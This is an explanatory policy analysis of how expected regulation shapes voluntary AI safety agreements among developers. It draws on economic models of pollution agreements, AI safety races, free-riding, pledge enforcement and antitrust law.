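A firm that does well under a voluntary agreement may show regulators that they could have asked for more. In the earlier pollution example, each unit of pollution cut is worth 20 to the public, and a regulator who believes that cutting q units costs q squared will require a cut of 10. Suppose the true cost is only half as much, so the firm can meet the requirement for 50 instead of the 100 the regulator expects. If a voluntary programme reveals the true cost, the best requirement for society doubles to 20 units and the firm's bill rises to 200. Society's net benefit rises from 150 to 200, but the firm would have done better to keep its true cost hidden.

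DuPont had the opposite interest. It was the world's leading producer of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, but its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, called for CFC production to fall by half by 1999. After new evidence in March 1988 that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, DuPont volunteered to stop producing them by 1999. In June 1990, governments amended the treaty to end all production by 2000.

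The Cato Institute article reports that many people credited DuPont's move with bringing about the tighter rule. By showing that substitutes were feasible, DuPont signalled that a ban would cost less than regulators had thought. Politicians may find such a signal more convincing than lobbying because the company is risking its own business. DuPont was well ahead in developing the substitutes, so it gained more from the ban than any competitor. Producers without substitutes had good reason to want DuPont to stay silent about their feasibility.

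Society may not gain from such signals. According to the article, better information helps if policymakers weigh the environment, profits and prices fairly. But a regulator who mainly wants to help a domestic company could use the same information to set a standard that shuts out the company's competitors and does little for the environment.

DuPont's competitors had to obey the same rule as DuPont, but a firm has less reason to reveal its strengths if regulators can treat it differently from its competitors. Lyon and Maxwell argued in 2016 that regulators may demand more of firms that have shown they are greener. In the pollution example, the firm that revealed its low costs would have to cut 20 units, while a competitor with equally low costs that kept quiet would have to cut only 10. A law that held each AI developer to its own published safety framework could have this effect, because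 the developer with the most ambitious framework would have the strictest legal duty. Developers who expected such a law would have a reason to write modest frameworks now.

A joint agreement reveals information about all its members at once. If the six signatories of the White House accord hire outside auditors and still release models on schedule, legislators will learn that mandatory audits are feasible. Developers that are confident of passing may not mind, but those that expect to struggle have a reason to keep the agreement's terms vague.

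A leading firm might also hold back to influence how strict the law will be. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two competing firms, one with a better product, and a regulator about to set a minimum quality standard. Quality can include environmental performance. An earlier version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), explains that such a standard normally leads both firms to raise quality and lower prices. Society gains, but the industry's profits fall because the two products become more alike and the firms compete harder on price.

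The leader would therefore like a weak standard. Lutz and colleagues found that it gets one by committing to a level of quality before the regulator acts, and that society is then worse off. In the usual form of such a model, the best standard for society rises with the leader's quality, because a wider gap between the products leaves more room to raise the lower one without driving the weaker firm out of business. So the leader gets a weaker standard by committing to lower quality than it would have chosen if the standard had come first.

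Early commitments to a voluntary standard can therefore be a form of holding back. If the leading AI developers agree on a modest level of testing while a law is still being drafted, they may appear to be ahead of the law while lowering what it will require. Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays between passing a law and issuing the detailed rules that put it into effect, because the delays give leading firms time to do this.

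These results seem to conflict with the previous section's argument that voluntary restraint makes a law weaker or less likely, but the two cases differ in what determines the law. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, campaigners push less hard for a law once firms have removed some of the pollution, so firms that mainly fear a public campaign have a reason to act early. In the examples here, a regulator sets the rule and asks for more when a firm has shown that it can do more, so firms that mainly fear a well-informed regulator have a reason to be careful about what they reveal.

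### Leaving the work to another company

A developer may also do less because it expects the law to apply to someone else. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a general-purpose developer that builds an AI model and a specialist, such as a hospital software company, that adapts and sells it. Each can spend money on the product's performance and safety, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

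The model has a fixed order of moves:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both, with strict penalties for falling short.
2. The developer chooses how much to invest in performance and safety.
3. The specialist sees the result and chooses how much to add.
4. The two companies share the revenue, which grows with both performance and safety.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

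In the paper's basic example, the two companies face the same costs and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the finished product has 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product up to at least 0.4, safety falls to 0.4, even though the product would have exceeded that level without the rule. The developer can stop its safety work altogether, because the specialist must reach 0.4 before it can sell anything, and the specialist does just enough to comply.

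The developer gains slightly from this, because its share of the revenue from safety, minus what it spends on safety, rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. The specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, but it stays in business because it still makes money on the product as a whole. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would have been without regulation. A lower minimum doesn't save the developer enough to make it change its plans. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer, although a very high one could drive the specialist out.

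Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule has this effect if two conditions hold. Costs must be quadratic, as in the pollution example, and both companies must be willing to invest in both safety and performance without regulation. The second condition holds when safety work lowers the cost of improving performance, leaves it unchanged, or raises it up to a limit. Safety never falls in this way if the rule applies only to the developer. The effect persisted in simulations where the two companies could choose how to split the revenue after learning the rule.

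In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of an application that writes clinical notes. If the law makes only the application's maker responsible for safety, the maker does more and the developer of the underlying model may do less. The product could therefore end up no safer.

In the model, a law could also help companies that can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose the two companies agree that each will do slightly more safety work. The specialist moves last, and once the developer has done its part, the specialist earns more by breaking the agreement. The developer foresees this and breaks it first. Legal minimums for both companies prevent this. In the basic example, a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product doubles the product's safety. Each company's gain from safety also rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, so both would pay something to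 have the law.

So far, the regulator has announced the rules before either company invests. The example can represent a law that is only expected if the developer has to invest before it knows whether the law will pass. If the developer thinks there is a 90% chance of a 0.4 minimum for the specialist, its best choice is to add only 0.025 units of safety. If the law passes, the specialist brings the product up to 0.4. If it fails, the specialist adds its usual 0.25 and the product has only 0.275, little more than half of what it would have had if nobody had expected a law.

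The developer cuts back only if it thinks the law is more than 80% likely when the minimum is 0.4, or more than 40% likely when the minimum is 0.45. A weak law can therefore do more damage if firms expect it and it never passes than if it takes effect. A developer that cuts back also has less reason to agree on safety standards with other developers, because it expects its customers to do the safety work.

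This reason for holding back applies only when the law will bind someone other than the developer, so it doesn't apply to the audit requirements and safety laws aimed at frontier developers themselves. The model also has just one developer, so it cannot show how competition between developers would change the result.

### What early movers can gain

Waiting also has disadvantages. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the power companies' willingness to invest early to three motives: securing resources that matter for competition, making use of complementary resources, and relieving outside pressure. The first probably applies to AI, because experienced safety researchers and auditors are scarce and will be harder to hire if a law makes every developer look for them at once.

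Firms that agree early can also gain experience that makes the law easier to comply with. In the three-case example, suppose that none of the work done under the agreement counts towards the law, but the practice makes later compliance 25 cheaper. The firm's costs are then the same as with full carry-over, so it would agree even when the agreement only cuts the law's probability from 95% to 90%. A developer that has spent a year learning to work with auditors may find a legal audit much easier, even if the law requires a different auditor and a different report.

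Rules elsewhere can have a similar effect. The Cato Institute article describes multinational companies that were preparing to comply with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, in the countries that had joined it. They hoped this would give them a head start if the United States introduced its own limits. Joining a national agreement on audits would likewise cost less for an AI developer that already has to pass a safety audit in one state.

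Firms that act early may also get a law that suits them, as DuPont did. The American organic food industry's trade association went further and campaigned for years for federal standards defining organic produce. After it succeeded, it expected the new official seal to bring rapid growth in organic dairy and soy products.

But a firm that expects to benefit from a law has little reason to join an agreement that would prevent it. Alcoa testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation, while other companies strongly opposed any limits. In 2003, the Cato Institute article found such divisions in the oil, car, aluminium and electricity industries, and no united effort by American business to forestall climate regulation. AI developers could divide in the same way. A developer that has already paid for outside audits may prefer a law that makes its competitors pay for them too. It would then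 want any voluntary agreement to lead to that law rather than replace it.

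## Can rivals hold an agreement together?

Most of the models so far treat an industry as a single firm. Rivals that try to avert a law together have an extra problem, because a company that stays out of their agreement avoids the law too.

### When one firm does all the work

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) works through an example with two identical firms. A firm that emits e units of pollution earns 100 − (10 − e)², so without any policy each firm emits 10 units and earns 100. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16. It lets the firms try to meet this target voluntarily, but if they fail, it will tax both at 4 per unit.

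Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units, because cutting further would cost more than it saved in tax. Each would earn 96 before tax and 64 after. If both firms join the agreement, they make the same cuts but pay no tax, so each earns 96. If only one joins, it must cut all 4 units itself and earns 84, while the other cuts nothing and earns 100.

| What a firm earns | If the other joins | If the other stays out |
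|---|---|---|
| Joins | 96 | 84 |
| Stays out | 100 | 64 |

A firm that expects the other to join does better by staying out, because it earns 100 instead of 96. But if it expects the other to stay out, it does better by joining, because it earns 84 instead of the 64 it would have left after the tax. So exactly one firm joins, and it could be either one.

The industry still meets the target, but at twice the necessary cost. Cutting 4 units costs 16 if one firm does it all and 8 if two firms cut 2 each, because each further cut is more expensive than the last. Together the firms earn 184 under the agreement. Under the regulator's tax they would earn 192 but pay 64 of it in tax, leaving 128, so both still prefer the agreement.

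A stricter target makes the agreement more fragile. To reduce total emissions to 12 units, the tax would have to be 8 per unit, and each firm would earn 36 after paying it. A firm that joined alone would have to cut 8 units, which would also leave it with 36. It would gain nothing by joining, so both firms might stay out, even though each would earn 84 if both joined.

Dawson and Segerson assume that the tax is certain if the firms miss the target. To extend their example, suppose the tax comes only with probability p. With the 16-unit target, a firm now expects to earn 100 − 36p if both firms stay out, and still earns 84 if it joins alone. It will join alone only if p is greater than 16/36, or about 0.44.

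A clause that voids the agreement unless both firms sign would help when the threat is weaker. Neither firm could then benefit from the other's work without joining, and both would gain from signing as long as p was above about 0.11.

### Why a weaker threat can bring more signatories

With more than two firms, Dawson and Segerson look for agreements that last without legal force, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. They prove that such an agreement always exists when a tax is certain to follow if the firms miss the target. It has the fewest members that can meet the target without being worse off than under the tax. Each member stays because, if it left, the others would abandon the agreement and all the firms would face the tax.

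Suppose five of the firms in the example have to cut 10 units in total or face the tax of 4 per unit. One firm acting alone would have to spend 100, which is all it earns. Two firms can cut 5 units each and earn 75 each, which is better than the 64 they would earn under the tax. The other three do nothing and earn 100 each. It may also happen that nobody joins, since no firm would act alone, but Dawson and Segerson expect firms to avoid this outcome because none of them does better under the tax.

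If the tax is uncertain, members have less to gain from averting it, so they will put up with less of the cost. More of them then have to share the work:

| Chance of the tax | Firms that join | Cut by each member | Cost to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 31% to 69% | 3 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| 18% to 30% | 4 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 12% to 17% | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 11% or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

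This table extends Dawson and Segerson's model and is not a result from their paper. As the tax becomes more likely, fewer firms sign, but the industry still meets the target in every row except the last. The table keeps the target fixed, whereas a real industry might respond to a stronger threat by agreeing to do more. A drop in signatories doesn't show that firms have become less willing to prevent a law, since a few very worried firms may be willing to do the other firms' share.

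Firms can sustain an agreement that some rivals stay out of only if the law would cost them clearly more than their share of the agreement. Dawson and Segerson also consider an efficient regulation that costs each firm no more than its equal share of the voluntary work. In that case, an agreement lasts only if every firm joins, and it brings the industry no gain. An AI law that required only the audits developers had already agreed on would be close to this case. Avoiding such a law would give a developer little reason to tolerate rivals who skipped the audits.

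Free-riding also limits how much restraint firms can offer. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, firms restrain themselves to discourage consumers from campaigning for a law. Firms acting separately can still discourage a campaign this way, but only if campaigning costs consumers more than it would need to if the firms acted together (Proposition 2).

For example, suppose a campaign would give a bill a 64% chance of passing, and the bill would cost each firm 100. Together, the firms would accept cuts costing up to 64 each, or 8 units. But if all the firms except one make that cut, the campaign is weaker, and the bill's chance might fall to 50%. The remaining firm would then expect to lose 50 by doing nothing and 64 by matching the others. Every firm can reason this way, so an agreement on 8 units would fail. An agreement on 7 units would hold if any firm's refusal would set off the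 campaign, because matching the others would cost 49 and refusing would cost at least 50.

Frontier developers may not avoid this problem just because there are so few of them. Maxwell and colleagues say that free-riding gets worse as the number of firms grows, but that the amount of restraint needed to prevent a campaign may rise or fall. They cite research by Arora and Cason that found voluntary pollution cuts were more likely in industries not dominated by a few large firms.

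### What makes cooperation easier for AI developers

Three researchers then working at OpenAI applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that a developer is more likely to invest in safety alongside its rivals if:

- it trusts them to do the same;
- it gains a lot when everyone cooperates;
- it loses little if it cooperates and they don't;
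- it gains little by cutting corners while they cooperate;
- it loses a lot when everyone cuts corners.

Suppose a developer earns 10 if it and its rival are both careful, and 12 if it cuts corners while the rival is careful. If the rival cuts corners, the developer earns 2 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners too. Trusting the rival to be careful doesn't remove the incentive to cut corners, because doing so earns 2 more whatever the rival does.

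According to Askell and colleagues, regulation helps by preventing developers from underinvesting in safety or by penalising them for it. A law that developers only expect can have a similar effect. If a developer that had cut corners would have to spend 6 to catch up once the law passed, while a careful one already complied, being careful would be the better choice whenever the law was more than one-third likely.

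This works only if the law would come regardless of what the developers do. In Dawson and Segerson's example, the threat is conditional, so the firm that stays out escapes the tax because the other joins. When firms expect a law whatever they do, staying out has a disadvantage. Free-riding is therefore a greater problem for agreements meant to prevent a law than for those meant to prepare for one.

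Askell and colleagues suggest that developers correct mistaken beliefs about each other's interests, do safety research together, open more of their work to outside scrutiny, and support rewards and penalties for safety. They also warn that developers have less reason to cooperate when the leading developers are close together, or when progress is so fast that the race resembles a game played only once. In a longer race, a developer that breaks its word has to worry about how its rivals will respond later.

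### Punishing broken pledges

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, The Anh Han and colleagues model AI development as a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions, which costs money, or ignore them at no cost. Ignoring them makes development 1.5 times as fast in the paper's main settings, but it risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings.

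The prize is so large that the other sums barely matter. If it is worth 100, two safe developers share it and earn 50 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so over the same period they would earn 75 each if they avoided disaster. An unsafe developer racing a safe one would earn 150, and the safe one almost nothing. Allowing for the risk of disaster, the average earnings are:

| Risk of disaster | Each developer, both safe | Each developer, both unsafe | Unsafe developer with a safe rival |
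|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

When the risk is below about 33%, a range Han and colleagues call region III, both developers do better if both take it. Between about 33% and 78%, in region II, both would be better off if both were safe, but each is drawn towards unsafe development. Above about 78%, in region I, safe development prevails without any intervention.

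Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. They compare two punishments for unsafe behaviour, both of which slow the offender down. The first punishes all risk-taking. This makes region II safer, but if punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it also stops developers in region III from taking risks that would benefit them both.

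The other approach punishes only developers that break a pledge. Before the race, each developer decides whether to pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment. The results differ by region:

- In region III, most developers refuse to pledge and take risks openly.
- In the lower part of region II, the most successful developers make the pledge, keep it and punish rivals who break it.
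- In the upper part of region II and in region I, most developers are safe without making a pledge.

Pledges therefore reduce unsafe development where it is harmful without discouraging it where it is beneficial. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews the three systems together and reaches the same conclusion.

Pledges work in this model partly because a developer can't refuse to pledge and still benefit from a rival's caution. Developers who pledge and punish act safely only with a rival who also pledges, and race unsafely against anyone else. At a 50% risk, a developer who faces one of them and refuses to pledge therefore earns 37.5 instead of 50. In Dawson and Segerson's example, by contrast, a firm that refuses to join benefits from the other's work. An AI agreement would resemble Han's model more closely if only members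 benefited, for example by sharing findings about security flaws with each other.

### Who detects a breach, and who punishes it?

In Han and colleagues' model, a developer always knows when its rival has broken a pledge. Either that developer or an outside institution can punish the rival, with similar results. But when the developer does the punishing and this slows it as much as it slows the rival, some developers make pledges and then break them.

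Cheating would be more attractive if rivals sometimes failed to detect it. In the example with a 50% risk, suppose also that a developer that breaks its pledge loses the race and earns nothing if its rival catches it early. Keeping the pledge earns 50 and an undetected breach earns 75, so cheating earns more on average unless the rival catches at least a third of breaches. AI developers can't easily see whether a rival has skipped an internal test. Askell and colleagues also note that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement.

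In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier developers, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They would have access to internal systems and training similar to that of employees. This could help detect breaches, but someone would still have to punish the violators. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing pledges through legal contracts, but none of the voluntary AI commitments described so far is known to be enforced that way.

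The model also leaves out harm to the public, since a disaster only takes away the careless developer's winnings. A 20% risk worth taking for both developers could be terrible for everyone else. If the model included that harm, region III would shrink, and the case for punishing developers that refused to pledge would be stronger. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that models of AI races mostly assume that the winner takes everything and neglect the social context. In a market where several developers can profit, falling behind rivals would hurt a developer less.

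*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in an experimental AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. A rival's unsafe choice in one round also strongly predicted an unsafe choice in the next, whereas a higher risk of disaster had no statistically clear effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which put language models through the same kind of race, reports that unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast as safe development and that a race lasted nine rounds on average.

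The experiment supports the assumption that developers respond to each other's behaviour. Such responses give developers a reason to keep to an agreement, but they also mean that a single breach, or even a false report of one, could set off others. The players' insensitivity to risk is a problem for the model, because its developers refuse pledges when the risk is low and accept them when it is higher.

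*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models another kind of pledge, in which firms agree to adopt different technologies and the firm with the more profitable one compensates the other. Compensation could also help settle who does the work in Dawson and Segerson's example. If the firm that stayed out paid the other 8, both would earn 92. But the firm that stays out has no reason to pay unless the other can credibly threaten to stop doing the work.

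### Why a leader may want both an agreement and a law

A safety-conscious developer may worry less about its own costs than about losing customers to rivals that stay out of the agreement. A later law would bind those rivals too.

Suppose a leading developer can sign an agreement that requires audits costing 25. Signing early brings it 10 in goodwill, but unless a law makes its rivals do the same audits, it will lose 30 in business to those that don't sign. If the law passes, the developer would have needed the audits anyway, and those it has already done count in full. Signing is worthwhile if the law is more than about 82% likely. If all its rivals signed too, the law would only need to be more than 60% likely. The expectation of a law can therefore partly make up for the missing signatures.

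This developer would not want its agreement to make the law less likely. At an 85% chance of the law, signing costs it 19.5 on average and staying out costs 21.25, so it signs. If signing lowered the chance to 70%, the expected cost of signing would rise to 24, and it would stay out. Another developer might sign to prevent the law, so two developers could sign the same agreement while one hopes the law passes and the other hopes it doesn't. This may be one reason some developers publicly call for regulation while making voluntary commitments.

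Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies that gain from legal minimums might even create such rules themselves, although their model doesn't cover rival developers.

A leading developer could also want a law because it would burden smaller competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A company that wants to stop rivals from cutting corners and one that wants to keep new rivals out may ask for the same law. The details of their positions, such as whether they accept lighter duties for small developers whose models pose little danger, would be better evidence of their motives.

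### Which safety agreements could break competition law?

The US Sherman Act restricts competitors from making agreements that limit trade. This is a problem for AI developers because an agreement strong enough to stop a race between them may also reduce competition.

Sharing technical information about security threats is probably the safest form of cooperation. In 2014, the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, that statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing.

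Agreements to slow development carry the most antitrust risk. According to Holland & Knight, they could count as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. Lawyers disagree about how a court would see them. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers have made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect.

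Joint testing standards lie somewhere between these cases. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. A standard that outside experts set and any developer can meet should be easier to defend than one the leading companies write for themselves.

An agreement can also break the law by limiting safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do more than the law required. Their agreement set a maximum, whereas an agreement on minimum safety tests leaves each company free to do more. AI developers that expect a law might be tempted to make an agreement like the carmakers', doing only what the law will require so that none of them spends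 more than its rivals.

In September 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

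Current and former US officials have doubted that developers need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for such cooperation, but offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine safety work. According to Mondaq, companies can ask the department to review a planned collaboration in advance, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

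That guidance would fill a gap left in December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for public comments on a replacement in early 2026, but had not issued one when aicentral described the process. Private lawsuits add to the risk. One was filed against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection.

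This uncertainty may discourage even lawful agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that possible antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from exploring joint safety work, and quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers can collaborate. Maxwell and colleagues argued that competition authorities should let firms coordinate voluntary pollution cuts, because firms acting separately may do nothing. Their argument supports joint work on safety more clearly than joint limits on output, since the firms in their model still compete over how much to produce.

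A safety law would remove much of this legal risk, because companies can each obey the same rule without making an agreement with one another. Developers that fear an antitrust suit therefore have another reason to wait for a law if they expect one soon. If they don't, they must either accept the risk or limit their agreement to measures that are easier to defend, such as sharing information about threats.

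## Do private agreements keep laws away?

An agreement meant to prevent a law works only if the people who would have pushed for the law lose interest in it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used survey experiments on American environmental activists, voters and government officials to test whether this happens. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes their work as a notable exception, because scholars had rarely asked whether private governance changes what voters want from the law.

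### How people respond to a voluntary programme

Participants first said whether they supported a law. The experiments covered six laws, including a ban on plastic food packaging, a ban on selling bluefin tuna and a rule requiring all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Participants then imagined that companies had volunteered to do something less drastic, and said again whether they supported the law.

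Malhotra and colleagues varied how many companies took part and how much they promised. In the packaging question, for example, either all or half of food and drink manufacturers would use containers with at least 30% or at least 70% recycled content. Some of the modest promises went little beyond existing rules. For cars, the modest promise was 40 miles per gallon, when the law already required new vehicles to average 38 to 39 by 2020.

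The table shows how many points support for a law fell, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant considered three laws, and the ranges cover the separate results for each law in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018).

| Group | People | All companies, demanding promise | All companies, modest promise | Half the companies, either promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
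| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a conservation group | 2,374 | 20–21 | 13–16 | 3 or less |
| Signatories of a climate petition | 1,722 | 17–19 | 10–13 | 1 or less |
| Government officials | 923 | 11–12 | 7–10 | 2 or less |

Voters also reacted more strongly when every company joined, but they did not distinguish between demanding and modest promises.

People seem to have cared about how many companies took part, not just how much the companies did in total. If half of the tuna fleet stays out of 40% of the waters, the overall restraint is about the same as if the whole fleet stays out of 20%. Yet across the six laws, a modest promise by all companies reduced support for the laws several times as much as a demanding promise by half of them. In Dawson and Segerson's model, by contrast, two firms out of five can avert a tax by making all the pollution cuts themselves, because the regulator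 looks only at total pollution.

A second survey of 608 officials varied company participation in smaller steps. Support for a law fell by 3 percentage points when 75% of companies joined, by 6 points when 95% joined and by 11 points when all joined. The last 5% of companies therefore reduced support almost as much as the first 95%. If legislators judge the White House accord in the same way, the absence of Microsoft and Amazon could remove much of its effect.

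The survey's design may exaggerate this difference. Most answers come from people who saw one version with all companies and another with half, and a partial programme looks worse next to a complete one. When Malhotra and colleagues counted only the officials' first reactions to the first programme they read about, the difference was smaller. Support fell by 9 points if all companies joined and by 4 points if half did.

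An industry that fears a law has a reason to get every company to sign a private agreement, even if that means weakening the terms. In an article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) describes simulations in which supporters of regulation prevail in 68% of cases if companies do nothing, 16% if all companies make a modest promise, and 4% if all make a demanding one. The modest promise thus brings most of the political benefit, and Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work.

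### What the experiments leave out

A change in support matters most when a vote is close. An 11-point fall would defeat a bill that 55 of 100 legislators favour, leaving it with 44 votes, but a bill that 80 favour would still pass with 69. The experiments can't show how often real bills are that close, or whether legislators vote the way they answer surveys.

The officials were also unusual. Only about 9% of those invited completed the first survey and 6% the second, and more than three-quarters of respondents worked in local government. In the first survey, however, the effects did not vary much by level of government.

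Participants had to assume that companies would do what they promised. They heard no campaigner call the promise empty, and no accident happened between their two answers. Outside the study, supporters of AI regulation could point out that nobody enforces the White House accord, and a serious security breach could undo any reassurance it had given.

The proposed laws were also much stricter than the promises, and five of the six were bans. An AI law, by contrast, might require little more than the audits that developers have already agreed to. Legislators might then see no need for it, or they might pass it because it would cost the industry little. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

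### Why a regulator tries less hard

Fleckinger and Glachant's model explains why even a regulator who wants the best for society might lose interest in a law. It has three stages:

1. The firm cuts its pollution by r units and can't reverse the cut.
2. The regulator tries to negotiate an agreement on a larger total cut. If both sides accept, the firm carries it out and there is no law.
3. If the talks fail, the regulator proposes the best law for society and decides how hard to push for it.

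Pushing for the law means gathering evidence and persuading legislators that it won't damage the industry too much. This work makes the law more likely to pass, but each further increase in its chances takes more effort than the last.

Let U(r) be the net benefit to society of the firm's early cut, U(q*) the net benefit of the best possible cut, and γ(p) the cost of giving the law a probability p of passing. The regulator keeps pushing until

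γ′(p) = U(q*) − U(r).

The left side is the cost of making the law slightly more likely, and the right side is what the law would add beyond the firm's own actions. An early cut raises U(r), so the law would add less and the regulator stops pushing for it at a lower probability of passage.

In the earlier pollution example (a public benefit of 20 per unit and a cost of q squared), the best law requires a cut of 10 units and brings a net benefit of 100. Suppose that giving the law a probability p of passing costs the regulator 100p². If the firm has done nothing, the regulator raises that probability to 50%. If the firm has already cut 2 units, which bring a net benefit of 36, the law would add only 64, and the regulator raises the probability to 32%. If the firm has cut 5 units, the regulator raises it to only 12.5%.

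Fleckinger and Glachant get the same pattern when the firm also lobbies against the law.

### When early restraint helps society

Whether society gains from the early cut depends on what the regulator can do next. In the example, the firm's best early cut is about 3.5 units. The table shows the outcome if the regulator can only pursue a law, and the outcome if it can negotiate an agreement and gets the most the firm will accept.

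| Early cut | What the regulator can do | Final cut | Firm's average cost | Society's average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pursue a law | 10 units (50% chance) or none | 50 | 25 |
| 3.5 units | Pursue a law | 10 units (21% chance) or 3.5 | 31 | 62 |
| None | Negotiate | 7.1 units | 50 | 91 |
| 3.5 units | Negotiate | 5.5 units | 31 | 80 |

If the regulator can only pursue a law, the firm's early cut makes a law much less likely but still benefits society. If the regulator had kept pushing for a 50% chance of a law, society would have been better off than before, because the firm's cut would remain even if the law failed. The regulator pushes less only because the effort saved is worth more than the extra chance of a law.

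If the regulator can negotiate, the same early cut harms society. After the cut, the firm expects to lose 31 without an agreement, down from 50, so the two sides agree on 5.5 units instead of 7.1.

A regulator with no bargaining power gains no more from an agreement than from pursuing a law. The firm then makes no early cut, because that would only improve what the regulator could get without an agreement. In the example, they agree on 1.3 units and society gains 25, compared with 62 if the regulator could only pursue a law. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that banning voluntary agreements would help society if the regulator is a weak negotiator and hurt it if the regulator is a strong one.

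These benefits depend on the firm keeping its word. Suppose the regulator settles for a 21% chance of a law because of the early cut of 3.5 units, and the firm abandons the cut once the law fails. Society's average net benefit is then about 17, compared with 25 if the firm had promised nothing. Companies do withdraw promises about AI. Wildeford cites Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the commitment in 2025.

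A voluntary programme can also postpone a law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models regulation, self-regulation and boycotts over time, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Fleckinger and Glachant's model has only one round, so it can't account for the harm from a delay. In AI that harm could be serious, since a law that arrives two years late may apply to much more capable systems.

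### Should rivals agree before they meet the government?

Fleckinger and Glachant also extended the model to several identical firms. When the regulator can only pursue a law, the firms free-ride on each other and do less early work separately than they would together. Coordinating would benefit both the firms and society.

Coordination has the opposite effect if the regulator is a strong negotiator and every firm has to sign the agreement. The firm that has done the least early work has the least to lose if talks fail, because it pays little if no law passes. The agreement therefore can't require more than that firm will accept. If the firms could coordinate in advance, they would have one of them do no early work, and the agreement would be even weaker. Fleckinger and Glachant advise regulators not to negotiate with firms that have already coordinated.

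An early pact between AI developers could therefore benefit the public if the government's only other option is a law, but it could weaken the terms of any agreement the government plans to negotiate with all of them. This assumes that developers make the pact to influence the government. They might also coordinate to share information about security threats, but the model doesn't cover that.

### Does passing a law remove the reason to agree?

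Fleckinger and Glachant argue that a firm would have no reason to agree if the regulator legislated first. This is clearly true of an agreement meant to replace the law, once the law has passed and its contents are fixed.

The paper also covers a regulator that is sure to get a law if it pursues one, but must work to move the law's requirements closer to what is best for society. Firms still always reach an agreement with the regulator, because an agreement saves it that work. So a near-certain law doesn't rule out agreement, as long as firms can still avert the law by signing. But the agreement replaces the law before it passes, so this case doesn't show what happens once a law is in place.

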